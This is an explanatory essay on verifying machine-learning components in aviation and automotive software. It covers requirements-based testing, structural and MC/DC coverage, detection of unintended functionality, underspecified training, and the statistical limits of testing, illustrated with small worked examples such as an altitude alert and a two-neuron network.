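# Verifying machine-learning systems: meeting requirements and detecting unintended functionality

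## The two goals of verification in conventional software

Verification is checking that a system meets its requirements. A requirement is a statement of what the system must do, precise enough to check. For aircraft, cars and trains, where a software error can kill people, developers verify software to a published standard and keep the evidence for others to inspect. As a second goal, those standards require developers to give grounds for confidence that the software does nothing beyond its requirements. Unintended functionality is anything a system can do that is not in its requirements, and an output that exhibits this functionality is unintended behaviour.

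Engineers developed their methods for both goals on programs that people write line by line. To build a machine-learning system, a developer instead collects examples, and an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the system reproduces the examples well enough. Because nobody writes down the steps that lead from input to output, detecting unintended functionality is much harder.

### One procedure for both goals

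Aviation authorities, including the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accept the DO-178C standard as a basis for approving airborne software. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) quotes section 6.1(d) of the standard, under which the executable code satisfies the software requirements and provides "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". Cofer summarizes this as the software implementing its requirements "and nothing else".

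Developers can be more certain that software meets its requirements than that it does nothing unintended. The list of requirements is finite, so a tester can check each one. But there is no end to the unintended things a program might do, and testing every possible input is infeasible for almost any real program, so a developer can only collect evidence that unintended behavior is unlikely.

The procedure starts with requirements-based tests, in which both the input and the expected output come from a requirement. Sun, Brain and colleagues (2017) stress in *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* that testers must not use the internal structure of the code. From their experience in the field, they estimate that tests at the most detailed level of requirements take two days per function. At that rate, a program of 250,000 lines, with 25 lines per function, would take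 20,000 days.

Even a complete set of these tests does not meet the second goal. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide to the earlier edition DO-178B, explains that programmers almost always create some structure that the top-level requirements do not determine. If nobody documents that structure, nobody writes tests for it, and checking the tests against the requirements will not reveal the gap.

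DO-178B addresses this with structural coverage, the share of a program's internal parts that a set of tests exercises. Engineers add probes to the code, run the requirements-based tests again, and record which parts execute. An official clarification reproduced by Hayhurst and colleagues explains that if the tests show that every intended function works, and the coverage record shows that the same tests reach all of the code, there is more reason to believe that no unintended function remains. The standard's drafters chose this measure because it was technically feasible, and they did not claim that it amounts to a proof.

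### An altitude alert with an extra branch

Suppose that an aircraft has an alert with one requirement: it must sound whenever the altitude is below 500 feet and stay silent otherwise. The program reads the altitude. It also receives a status code, a number from 0 to 255, from another unit on board. The programmer has written two lines:

```
alert := altitude < 500;
if status = 77 then alert := false; end if;
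```

A careful tester takes values just below, on and just above the limit, since errors tend to cluster there, and adds two extremes. The alert should sound at 50 and 499 feet and stay silent at 500, 501 and 30,000. The requirement does not mention the status code, so the tester leaves it at its usual value of 0, and all five tests pass. But if an aircraft's status code is 77, the alert will not sound when it descends through 500 feet. The extra branch breaks the requirement only for inputs that the tester had no reason to choose.

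The coverage record shows that in five tests the program never executed the assignment inside the second line, and someone has to explain why. Hayhurst and colleagues list the four explanations that DO-178B recognises, which lead to quite different repairs.

The tester may have overlooked an existing requirement about code 77, in which case the remedy is another test. Or the requirements may be incomplete. Maintenance crews might have wanted a quiet hangar, and the programmer added the branch without anyone recording the decision. The developers then have to write the requirement down, and safety engineers have to decide whether they can accept an alert that a single number switches off. The branch may also be dead code, such as a leftover from debugging, which the programmer should delete. Finally, it may be deactivated code, which the developer keeps on purpose because it serves a different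 aircraft model. Deactivated code can stay if the developer shows that nothing can trigger it in this model.

Coverage shows which code the tests have not exercised, but any new test still has to come from a requirement. Suppose a tester instead read the second line of the program, wrote a test with status 77 and an altitude of 300 feet, saw that the program returns silence, and entered silence as the expected result. The test would pass and coverage would rise to 100 percent, but the fault would still be there. The clarifications to DO-178B call this structural testing and reject it, because a tester who starts from the code tends to take whatever the code does as correct. A test written from the code also cannot uncover a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement.

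### How thoroughly the tests must exercise the code

The standard requires tests to exercise the code more thoroughly when a failure would be more serious. Each item of aircraft software has a design assurance level, from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. At levels A to C, the tests must execute every statement. At levels A and B, they must also drive every decision to both true and false. Only level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Level D requires tests of the software's high-level requirements but no structural coverage, so there is less evidence for the second goal when a failure would be less serious.

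A decision is a logical expression, and its conditions are the simple true-or-false statements inside it. For example, a more elaborate alert might sound when A and (B or C) holds, where A stands for "the landing gear is up", B for "the altitude is below 500 feet" and C for "the aircraft is sinking too fast". Two tests are enough to make this decision true once and false once, for instance by changing only the gear position while the aircraft is below 500 feet and sinking slowly. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten B and C and written only A.

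MC/DC closes that loophole. It requires that the tests use every entry and exit point of the program, that every condition and every decision take both values, and that each condition independently affect the outcome. The plainest way to show independence is to change one condition, hold the others fixed, and watch the outcome change. Four tests do this for the alert:

| Test | A | B | C | A and (B or C) |
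|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | true |
| FTF | false | true | false | false |
| TFF | true | false | false | false |
| TFT | true | false | true | true |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes. It also changes between TTF and TFF, which differ only in B, and between TFF and TFT, which differ only in C. If the programmer had left out C, TFT would fail, and if they had written "or" instead of "and", FTF would fail.

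MC/DC is attractive because it can require far fewer tests than checking every combination of conditions. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests under MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ for every combination. The difference is small for three conditions, where the minimum is four tests instead of eight. For 36 conditions, the minimum is 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Expressions of that size are rare, but Hayhurst and colleagues report two with 36 or more conditions among about 20,000 in the software of five airborne units.

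Measuring coverage can also help catch simple coding errors. In one of the tutorial's examples, the requirement is A and (B xor C), where "xor" means that exactly one of the two holds, and the programmer types B in place of A. Four tests that the reviewers had accepted all pass, but the coverage analysis shows that they do not fully exercise the faulty expression. If an engineer then uses the requirement to write a test for a missing case, such as A true, B false and C true, the test fails and reveals the error. A gap in coverage may therefore point to extra code or to wrong code, so measuring coverage serves both goals.

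### What full coverage leaves open

None of the four tests in the table sets both B and C to true, so they cannot distinguish "B or C" from "B xor C". A program that used "B xor C" would pass all four tests but give no alert when the aircraft is both low and sinking too fast, which is when the pilot needs the alert most.

Tests that achieve full coverage can also miss an incorrect number. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a comparison that should switch its output on above 2,500 feet. Tests at 25 and 32,000 feet satisfy MC/DC because the outcome is false once and true once. They would also satisfy it if the programmer had typed 25,000 by mistake. Only tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 feet confirm the limit, and choosing them requires a careful reading of the requirement. Coverage records that the faulty line ran, but whether the tests reveal the error depends on the choice of inputs and expected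 outputs.

An unintended function can hide in executed code too. Suppose that the first altitude alert had a single line, which looks its limit up in a table of 256 entries, one for each status code:

```
alert := altitude < threshold(status);
```

Every entry holds 500 except number 77, which holds 0. The alert is still silent whenever the code is 77, but there is no longer an extra branch to find. The five original tests execute the only statement, produce both outcomes and fully satisfy MC/DC. The unintended function is now in the data instead of the instructions. An engineer can still find it by reading the table, because the table is short and each number has a plain meaning.

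Coverage also doesn't reveal missing requirements. If nobody specified what the alert should do when the altimeter fails, there is no requirement to test and no code to leave unexecuted, so every coverage measure can still reach 100 percent. Finding the omission requires people who understand the aircraft and its hazards.

### The same distinction outside DO-178C

Car makers follow a different standard, ISO 26262, but use much the same procedure. Its Part 6, on software, grades rigour by Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest, the reverse of the aviation order. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, count 83 methods in Part 6, including four for deriving a software unit's test cases from requirements and three metrics for the code coverage those cases achieve. The standard gives two purposes for measuring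 a unit's coverage: to judge whether the test cases are complete, and to show that the unit has no unintended functionality.

A more recent scheme separates the goals more sharply. It began at an FAA workshop in December 2015, where specialists set out to identify the properties that justify approving a product for use on an aircraft, without prescribing a method. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains the three they settled on. Intent means that the written record of what the product should do correctly and completely describes what its stakeholders want, including safety engineers and regulators. Correctness means that the product matches that record under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product not required by the record has "no unacceptable impact", meaning no impact that compromises the safety assessment.

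The altitude alert shows how these properties differ. If pilots need a warning at 1,000 feet but the requirement specifies 500, a program that uses 500 has Correctness but lacks Intent. The product may still have Innocuity if an extra branch only writes code 77 to a maintenance log, but not if it contains the branch that silences the alert.

Innocuity is thus more lenient than "and nothing else", since it allows extra functions that do no harm. Holloway gives two reasons for not banning them outright: developers reuse existing components of which they need only a part, and design decisions create new requirements, whose effects on safety somebody has to check. But a developer who wants to argue that the extra functions are harmless must first know what they are. Holloway also admits that nobody has yet shown conclusively that the three properties suffice. *From Skepticism to Understanding*,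 a NASA paper on the scheme, lists as misconceptions the beliefs that the scheme introduces fundamentally new concepts and that it applies only to aviation.

### Programs that come from data

A neural network is the kind of machine-learning system that raises these questions most often. It consists of many small computing units, the neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron takes several numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with one further number b, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice replaces negative sums with zero:

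y = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

With weights 2 and −1 and b = −3, the inputs 4 and 1 give an output of 4, while the inputs 1 and 1 give 0. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a network for images, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels and the last layer outputs the answer. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, works through a hypothetical example at the highest design assurance level. In this example, a network uses camera images after touchdown to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line of the runway and at what angle it points.

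Training sets the weights. People in aviation mostly discuss supervised offline learning, in which the developer assembles a training set of inputs, each paired with the right answer. An algorithm measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Training ends before the system enters service, and the weights stay fixed after that.

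Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data determines how a machine-learning system behaves, whereas instructions determine how ordinary software behaves. A network resembles the alert with the lookup table, except that it may have millions of entries, its weights, and no single weight has a meaning an engineer could check. The program that runs the network is short, and almost any input executes nearly all of it, so engineers learn almost nothing about the weights from code coverage.

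The training set cannot replace the missing specification either. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set is necessarily incomplete and may not be representative. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a trained model: the chosen type of model may be unable to express the right function, the training set is only a sample of the possible inputs, and the training algorithm may not find the best weights for that sample.

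Because a network can reproduce its training examples and still fail on others, developers keep back some of the labelled data as a held-out test set and measure the trained model on it. Paul and colleagues set a stricter requirement: the data for the final qualification must be independent of all the data that developers used to build and tune the network. A score of 99 percent on 10,000 held-out images means 100 wrong answers. That score supports a prediction about new images only to the extent that they resemble the test images.

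How closely the test data must resemble the inputs the system receives in operation depends on the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system must work. For a network that steers an aircraft along a runway, this would include the runways, weather, lighting and cameras. A collection of images may not cover that range. Cofer and his colleagues wanted such a network to fail, so they trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. A test set held out from the same morning images would not have revealed the problem.

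## How wrong behaviour in a trained model differs from a software fault

To make a runway network fail, Darren Cofer and his colleagues withheld afternoon images from its training. They did not need to put an error in its code. Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace who served on the committee behind DO-178C, builds a general argument on the possibility of such failures in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*. He says that an unintended behaviour in conventional software is associated with something an engineer can identify, such as particular lines of code, so structural coverage can help to find it.

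In a trained model, unintended behaviour can emerge from the data. An input unlike any in the training set can produce a combination of neuron outputs that never occurred during training, leading to an unexpected and possibly dangerous answer. Nobody added code to produce that answer, so searching for extra code will not reveal the cause. This affects how to look for failures, but does not imply that trained models fail more often than programs do.

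### A network of two neurons

A very small network is enough to show the problem. It has one input x, which can take any value from 0 to 1, and the requirement is that the output y equal x. There are two neurons, h1 and h2:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, x − 0.9)
y  = h1 + 50·h2
```

Up to x = 0.9, h2 is 0 and y equals x. Above 0.9, y rises 51 times as fast as x, so y is 3.45 at x = 0.95 and 6 at x = 1.

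Suppose all the data the developer collected lie between 0 and 0.9. The held-out test set comes from the same source, so the network makes no errors on it, and would still make none if the set were a hundred times larger. The code that computes the maximum and the sum is also correct.

Training can leave a weight of 50 in place because a training algorithm changes a weight only if the change reduces the error on the training examples, and h2 is 0 on every one of them. The weight, c, therefore does not affect the network's output on the training data, and it keeps whatever value it started with. The output at x = 1 does depend on c. It is 1 + 0.1c, which is 6 if c is 50, 0.7 if c is −3, and right only if c is 0. Many developers add a penalty on large weights, which would push c towards 0. That happens to be right here because the intended function continues in a straight line. If the output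 were supposed to level off at 0.9, the same penalty would lead to a wrong answer.

### Nothing to inspect and nothing to trace

An engineer who knows that x = 1 gives 6 can correct the network in more than one way. Changing 50 to 0 works, and so does changing 0.9 to 1, because h2 then stays at 0 over the whole range. No design document gives a value for either number, so neither is the faulty one. The 50 looks suspicious here only because there are so few numbers, and it would not stand out among millions of weights. A function planted on purpose would be just as hard to see in the code.

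Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, still apply to trained models. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If a specification exists but nobody can interpret the implementation, only 26 percent of the verification methods, such as inspections and walkthroughs, still apply, compared with 97 percent of the testing methods. If people can read the implementation but have no specification, about half of each remain. An unreadable model can therefore still be tested if someone can specify what it should do. For tasks such as recognising pedestrians, that specification is often missing because no set of rules fully defines what a pedestrian looks like.

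Even if engineers could interpret an individual weight, they could not trace it to a specific requirement. In an ordinary aviation project, a reviewer can ask which requirement any line of code serves. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) calls such traceability objectives irrelevant for a trained model, because neither its weights nor its lines of code represent design choices that go back to specific requirements. In the small network, the requirement y = x explains the weights as a whole, but no single weight can be traced to it.

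Developers can trace how a model was produced. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare European and American approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, and report that European guidance calls for a record running from the raw data through the training runs to the final model. This record helps engineers find the cause of a known error, but is much less useful for finding an unwanted function, because every weight in the model has the same history.

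### Errors that a model may make

A conventional program that gives the wrong output for one input has a fault, but the requirements for a trained model usually allow some errors. Bezzecchi and colleagues list "expected error", a statistical measure of the error in a model's predictions, among the characteristics for which the FAA expects developers to write requirements. If a model must be right 99 percent of the time, a single wrong answer does not breach the requirement. An engineer also cannot tell from that answer alone whether it is one of the permitted errors or the first sign of an unintended function.

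Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, point out that software engineers measure an error against what the system is required to do, while in machine learning an error is the distance from a reference value, such as the right answer in the data. A model's output can therefore be inaccurate by the second measure but acceptable in operation, or accurate but dangerous. In one of their examples, a lane-keeping system correctly measures its distance to a lane marking, but road workers have removed that marking and it no longer bounds the lane. In another, an unmanned aircraft has learned to avoid collisions by banking left, which earns it the best score in training, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right when they meet head-on.

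The lane-keeping system fails because its training data contained no removed markings. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) contrast familiar software defects, such as division by zero, with a defect specific to training data, in which inputs lie within the operational design domain but are unlike the training data. Inputs from 0.9 to 1 are a simple example. A reviewer can recognise a possible division by zero from the program alone, but has to know which data the developer collected to see that x = 0.95 is a risk. The gap isn't visible in the outputs either, because the network returns a number for 0.95 just as it does for 0.5.

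### What retraining changes

If a programmer deletes the branch that silences the altitude alert for status code 77, engineers can work out which parts of the program depend on that branch. Retraining a model may change every weight at once, which makes its effects harder to trace.

Suppose the developer of the small network adds the missing example, x = 1 with the answer 1, and the algorithm takes one step on it. Before the step, the output for x = 1 is 5 too high. A standard rule reduces each weight by the product of the error, the value that the weight multiplies, and a step size, here 0.1. Since h1 is 1 and h2 is 0.1, the weight on h1 falls from 1 to 0.5, while the weight on h2 falls only from 50 to 49.95. The output for x = 0.5, which was right before the step, is now 0.25. If the old examples stay in the training set, later steps restore the right output, because only one setting of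 these two weights fits all the data. A large network usually has many settings that fit about equally well, and the developer does not choose among them.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 networks of one design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. All 50 networks scored about 75.9 percent on held-out images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, but any two of them gave different answers for an average of 16 percent of the images. Among 30 larger and more accurate networks that shared most of their training, the average was 6.4 percent. The experiment did not involve repairing a model, but it suggests that a developer who retrains a model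 to remove one error may change many other answers while the score stays the same.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. To test whether the differences between such models matter, they gave the same 50 networks distorted photographs. On heavily pixelated images, the networks' average accuracy was 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times the spread on ordinary images. On images with altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict how well it would do on distorted ones.

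They found the same thing in ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease. The versions differed only in the starting weights for the last stage of training, but their performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

Some errors come back every time a model is retrained. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helps to predict the label in the data, so any model that scores as well as possible will use it, and changing the seed won't fix the error. Someone who studies the data closely might notice the ink. With an underspecified process, by contrast, a reviewer could have the code, the data and the held-out scores and still be unable to tell the good models from the bad ones. This strongly supports Cofer's argument.

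*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports similar variation in speech recognition. Across six seeds, word error rates spanned 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings and 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. Relative to the average error rate, the spread was 1.1 percent on easy recordings from the original collection, 4.7 percent on hard ones and 18.6 percent on the other collection. The increase therefore comes partly from difficulty but mostly from the change of source.

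A developer could train models from many random seeds and keep the best one. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines this approach for certified robustness, a proof that no change to the input below a certain size alters a model's answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another. But for networks trained on a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation between results on the two test sets was only 31.1 percent, so a seed that did well on one may have done so by chance.

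These experiments are limited because most of the stress tests used inputs of a kind missing from the training data. If a system has to work on pixelated images, its developer should have collected some, and equally good models might then differ less. But the missing data would not explain why the models disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary images.

### Where unintended behaviour can lie

Cofer divides unintended behaviour in trained models into failures of generalisation, stability and robustness. Generalisation is about new inputs inside the operational design domain, "between" the training points. Stability is about small changes to an input. In the two-neuron network, for example, raising the input from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the output from 0.9 to 1.41. Robustness is about inputs near the boundary of the domain, which Cofer compares to the abnormal inputs that testers try on conventional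 software.

He also gives an example from a collision-avoidance network. He and two colleagues used a tool that proves properties of networks to confirm that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

The FAA uses the term differently, at least as Bezzecchi and colleagues report it from the agency's meetings with industry. There, intended behaviour is the model's output for any input within the operational design domain, and unintended behaviour is its output for an input outside. The two usages classify the small network's outputs quite differently:

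| x | Position | y | Cofer's category | FAA's reported term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | among the training data | 0.5 | none, the output is right | intended |
| 0.95 | in the domain, beyond the data | 3.45 | generalisation | intended |
| 1 | edge of the domain | 6 | robustness | intended |
| 1.2 | just outside the domain | 16.2 | robustness | unintended |

Calling an output of 6 intended sounds strange, but the FAA describes the error in other terms, including the model's precision and "data completeness", which means that the data must cover the whole domain of valid inputs. The small network's data are incomplete because they include nothing above 0.9. Both approaches can therefore catch the problem, but they differ on what it means to claim that a system has no unintended behaviour. In the FAA's sense, a developer could support that claim by blocking every input from outside the domain.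 DO-178C's broader sense covers anything beyond the requirements, so the developer would also need evidence about behaviour on inputs inside the domain.

Cofer relates stability to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make the model get them wrong. Many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a neuron reads 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01, the neuron's sum rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.01. Testing with random noise can therefore make a model look far more stable than it is against an attacker.

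Smith and colleagues count these alterations among the input errors that can turn a safe output into a hazardous one. The result cannot be traced to a single pixel or weight. The weakness may also be specific to one trained model rather than a property of the design. D'Amour and colleagues used a simplified network that they could analyse mathematically, and chose a small shift of the inputs to harm one trained model. The shift tripled that model's mean squared error but hardly changed the error of an equally accurate model with different random weights.

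### Faults that do sit in the code

Machine-learning systems also contain plenty of ordinary code with ordinary mistakes. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) collected bug reports and repairs from projects that use three popular neural-network libraries. In a random sample of 100, 97 were about generic programming bugs. The researchers filtered out generic bugs to focus on faults specific to deep learning, then gathered 375 such faults, of 92 types, from 1,059 documents and interviews with 20 developers.

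A reviewer could also find many of these mistakes, such as data in the wrong shape or a missing data preparation step, by reading the program. One developer had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order and could not understand how the program had run at all.

Later studies found similar faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts a selection of known faults by this taxonomy. Seven concern settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, five concern the function that a neuron applies to the sum of its weighted inputs, and three are missing preparation steps. For systems that run on many machines, the categories in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) include installing software packages and setting up communication. *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems*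 (2024) cites a study of bugs inside TensorFlow, a popular library, which found that they shared features with bugs in traditional software.

These counts do not measure the share of wrong behaviour that comes from code, because researchers can only count the faults that developers write down, and developers mostly write down what they can fix by editing a program. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), for instance, identifies faults by comparing the source code before and after the repair, so an error that someone fixed with better data would hardly show up.

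In interviews by Humbatova and colleagues, developers mentioned a lack of training data 14 times, but it never came up in the online documents. In a survey of 21 other developers, 95 percent had run into problems with training data, more than for any other category, and 78 percent of those said such problems took a lot of effort to find and fix. The sample is small, but the results fit the researchers' observation that a network can behave wrongly even if the code that builds it has no bugs.

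The mistake may also be in code that never reaches the aircraft, such as a badly chosen learning rate in the training program. Only the resulting weights are loaded onto the aircraft, and the program that runs them may be flawless. A careful review of the training program can prevent such faults, but a review of the airborne code would miss them. None of the 92 types is a fault that someone located in the weights themselves. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, likewise say that a machine-learning bug may be in the data, the learning program or the underlying library.

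### Is it only a difference of degree?

A sceptic could say that conventional software fails in all of these ways too. A missing requirement, such as the one for a failed altimeter, leaves a gap that no coverage measure reveals. Salay and Czarnecki note that programmed software also has bugs and therefore an "error rate". Repairs to ordinary code can also go wrong, and *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (2024) cites a finding that fixing one bug in a deep-learning program may introduce new ones. The altitude alert with a table of 256 limits used no neural network, yet its unintended function was in the data.

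Underspecification also occurs in models other than neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues show it in a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives 0.2, as does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Such pairs fit the early data equally well but can give forecasts of the peak that differ by orders of magnitude.

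The sceptic is right that Cofer's premise about conventional software holds usually but not always. Even the error in the two-neuron network could have been found by testing against the requirement. The requirement is precise, so a tester working from it would try x = 1, just as the tester of the altitude alert tried 500 feet, and would see the incorrect output of 6. The developer missed the error because he or she relied on held-out data instead of tests based on the requirement.

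But the error could be somewhere no tester had a reason to look. Three more neurons could add a spike to the output between x = 0.44 and x = 0.46 and leave every other value unchanged. In a conventional program, an exception like that would normally need a branch or a table entry, which a coverage record or a reviewer might expose. A network needs only different numbers in the same formula that produces all the correct outputs. This difference matters to anyone searching for unintended functions, even if the sceptic is right that both kinds of system can have them.

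It matters more in practice as the number of inputs grows. With a single input, a tester can try 10,000 evenly spaced values and would find this spike, though perhaps not a much narrower one. Nobody can test camera images that densely, and usually no formula gives the right answer for each image. Cofer made a similar distinction in 2023. He thought developers might be able to demonstrate the absence of unintended functionality in networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, using mathematical proofs or extremely dense test data, but that complex networks, such as those that process images, could not yet meet that objective.

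## Checking a model against its stated requirements by test and by proof

Engineers cannot trace a network's weights to a requirement, but they can check whether the network meets it. They can run the network on a random sample of inputs and count the errors, write tests for one requirement at a time, or prove that the requirement holds for every input in some region. These methods mainly serve the first goal of verification, showing that the system meets its requirements. In a few cases, a proof also serves the second goal, detecting unintended functionality.

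### How much a run of passed tests shows

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer for a fraction p of the inputs it meets in operation. If a tester draws n inputs at random from the same source, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures wants to conclude that p is below some limit. The usual standard is 95 percent confidence, which means that a model with an error rate right at the limit would pass every test only 5 percent of the time:

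(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. For a limit of one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. When the limit p is small, the number of tests required is close to 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. If one test fails, the total required rises to about 4.7/p.

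By the same reasoning, tests easily miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs once in a million inputs, 10,000 random tests have a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10000, or about 1 percent, of triggering it at least once. Yet a system that processes ten inputs a second would exhibit it about every 28 hours on average.

All of this assumes that test inputs follow the same distribution as inputs in operation. Suppose that the two-neuron network from the previous section, which is right up to x = 0.9 and wrong above it, receives inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 in operation. A tenth of them will give a wrong output, and 29 tests drawn the same way have a 95 percent chance of including one. But if the tester draws from the developer's data, which stop at 0.9, even 3 million tests will all pass, and the formula will put the error rate below one in a million when it is really one in ten.

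The tests also have to be independent. Three thousand consecutive frames from one landing show the same runway in the same light, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests.

Even a valid bound limits only the average error rate. A model that always fails on one runway at dusk can have an error rate below one in a thousand if aircraft rarely land there at that hour. The bound does not show which inputs fail, and it applies only to the model the tester ran, so earlier tests do not count toward a bound for a retrained model.

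### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

The strictest aviation requirements allow a failure probability far below one in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system whose probability of failure must be no more than 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still expect to wait 114 years. A single failure would also leave the estimate very uncertain. To claim the target with 95 percent confidence from a run without failures, they would need to test for about three times as long.

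Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the target of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a system that takes ten inputs a second. On this projection, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

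Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently in operation. A system that takes one input a day, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second, would need a little over a year of testing. But a digital flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. The tester must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. If the inputs are camera images, someone may have to label every image.

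These figures apply to all software, trained or not. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic. He argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

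Statistical testing can support a claim of one error in a thousand, and perhaps one in a million, but not the lower rates that aviation requires for its most critical functions. This limit matters more for a trained model than for conventional software, because design reviews and structural coverage provide less of the missing evidence.

### Test images made from a requirement

A random sample may contain almost no examples of the situation that a requirement describes. For the altitude alert, the tester could choose 499 and 500 feet. But checking what a driving model does when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead requires images of that situation, and no practical formula over pixels defines "a vehicle in the same lane".

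In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) propose using an image generator to produce these tests. They start with requirements of the form "if a precondition holds, the model shall satisfy a postcondition". They derived one from a Virginia law against following too closely: if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the model shall not accelerate. This requirement covers only the shortest distances and does not demand braking, so a model that breaks it also breaks the law. But a model could meet it and still follow too closely at 15 metres.

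Each precondition combines features from a glossary, such as "in front" and "in the same lane". Software labels every training image with the features it contains. For the driving images, the researchers used a scene graph, which records the objects in a picture and their positions relative to the car. For photographs of faces, they used another trained model to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person wears eyeglasses.

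The researchers next picked out the training images that satisfy a given precondition and used them to fine-tune Flux, an existing text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. They trained a small set of extra weights and left the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning took an average of 52 to 83 minutes per requirement on a single graphics processor, depending on the dataset. Without fine-tuning, Flux produced driving scenes with a shifting camera position and cars going the wrong way.

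They prompted the fine-tuned generator with the precondition, passed the images to the model under test, and checked each output against the postcondition. In the example above, the acceleration must be zero or less. Nobody has to label the new images, provided that the generator has drawn what the prompt described.

Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for four image collections: six for handwritten digits, six for faces, seven for simulated driving, and four for animals in ImageNet. Some require the same answer despite an unusual feature, so a very thick 7 must still be classified as a 7. On the first three collections, separate classifiers labeled 91.9 percent of the generated images as matching their preconditions, although the average for driving was only 82.3 percent. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements for these collections. A digit classifier with 99.49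 percent accuracy on its standard test set did worst on very thick sevens, which are rare in that collection.

### Errors in the model, the requirement or the picture

A model can fail a test because the requirement is incomplete. One requirement for a driving model was that it slow down if a red or yellow light controls its lane, and the model violated this very often. When the researchers looked at the failures, they saw red lights a long way down the road. The requirement didn't specify a distance, and they suggest that a developer might add "within 25 meters". These failures are useful for correcting the requirement but provide little evidence about the model.

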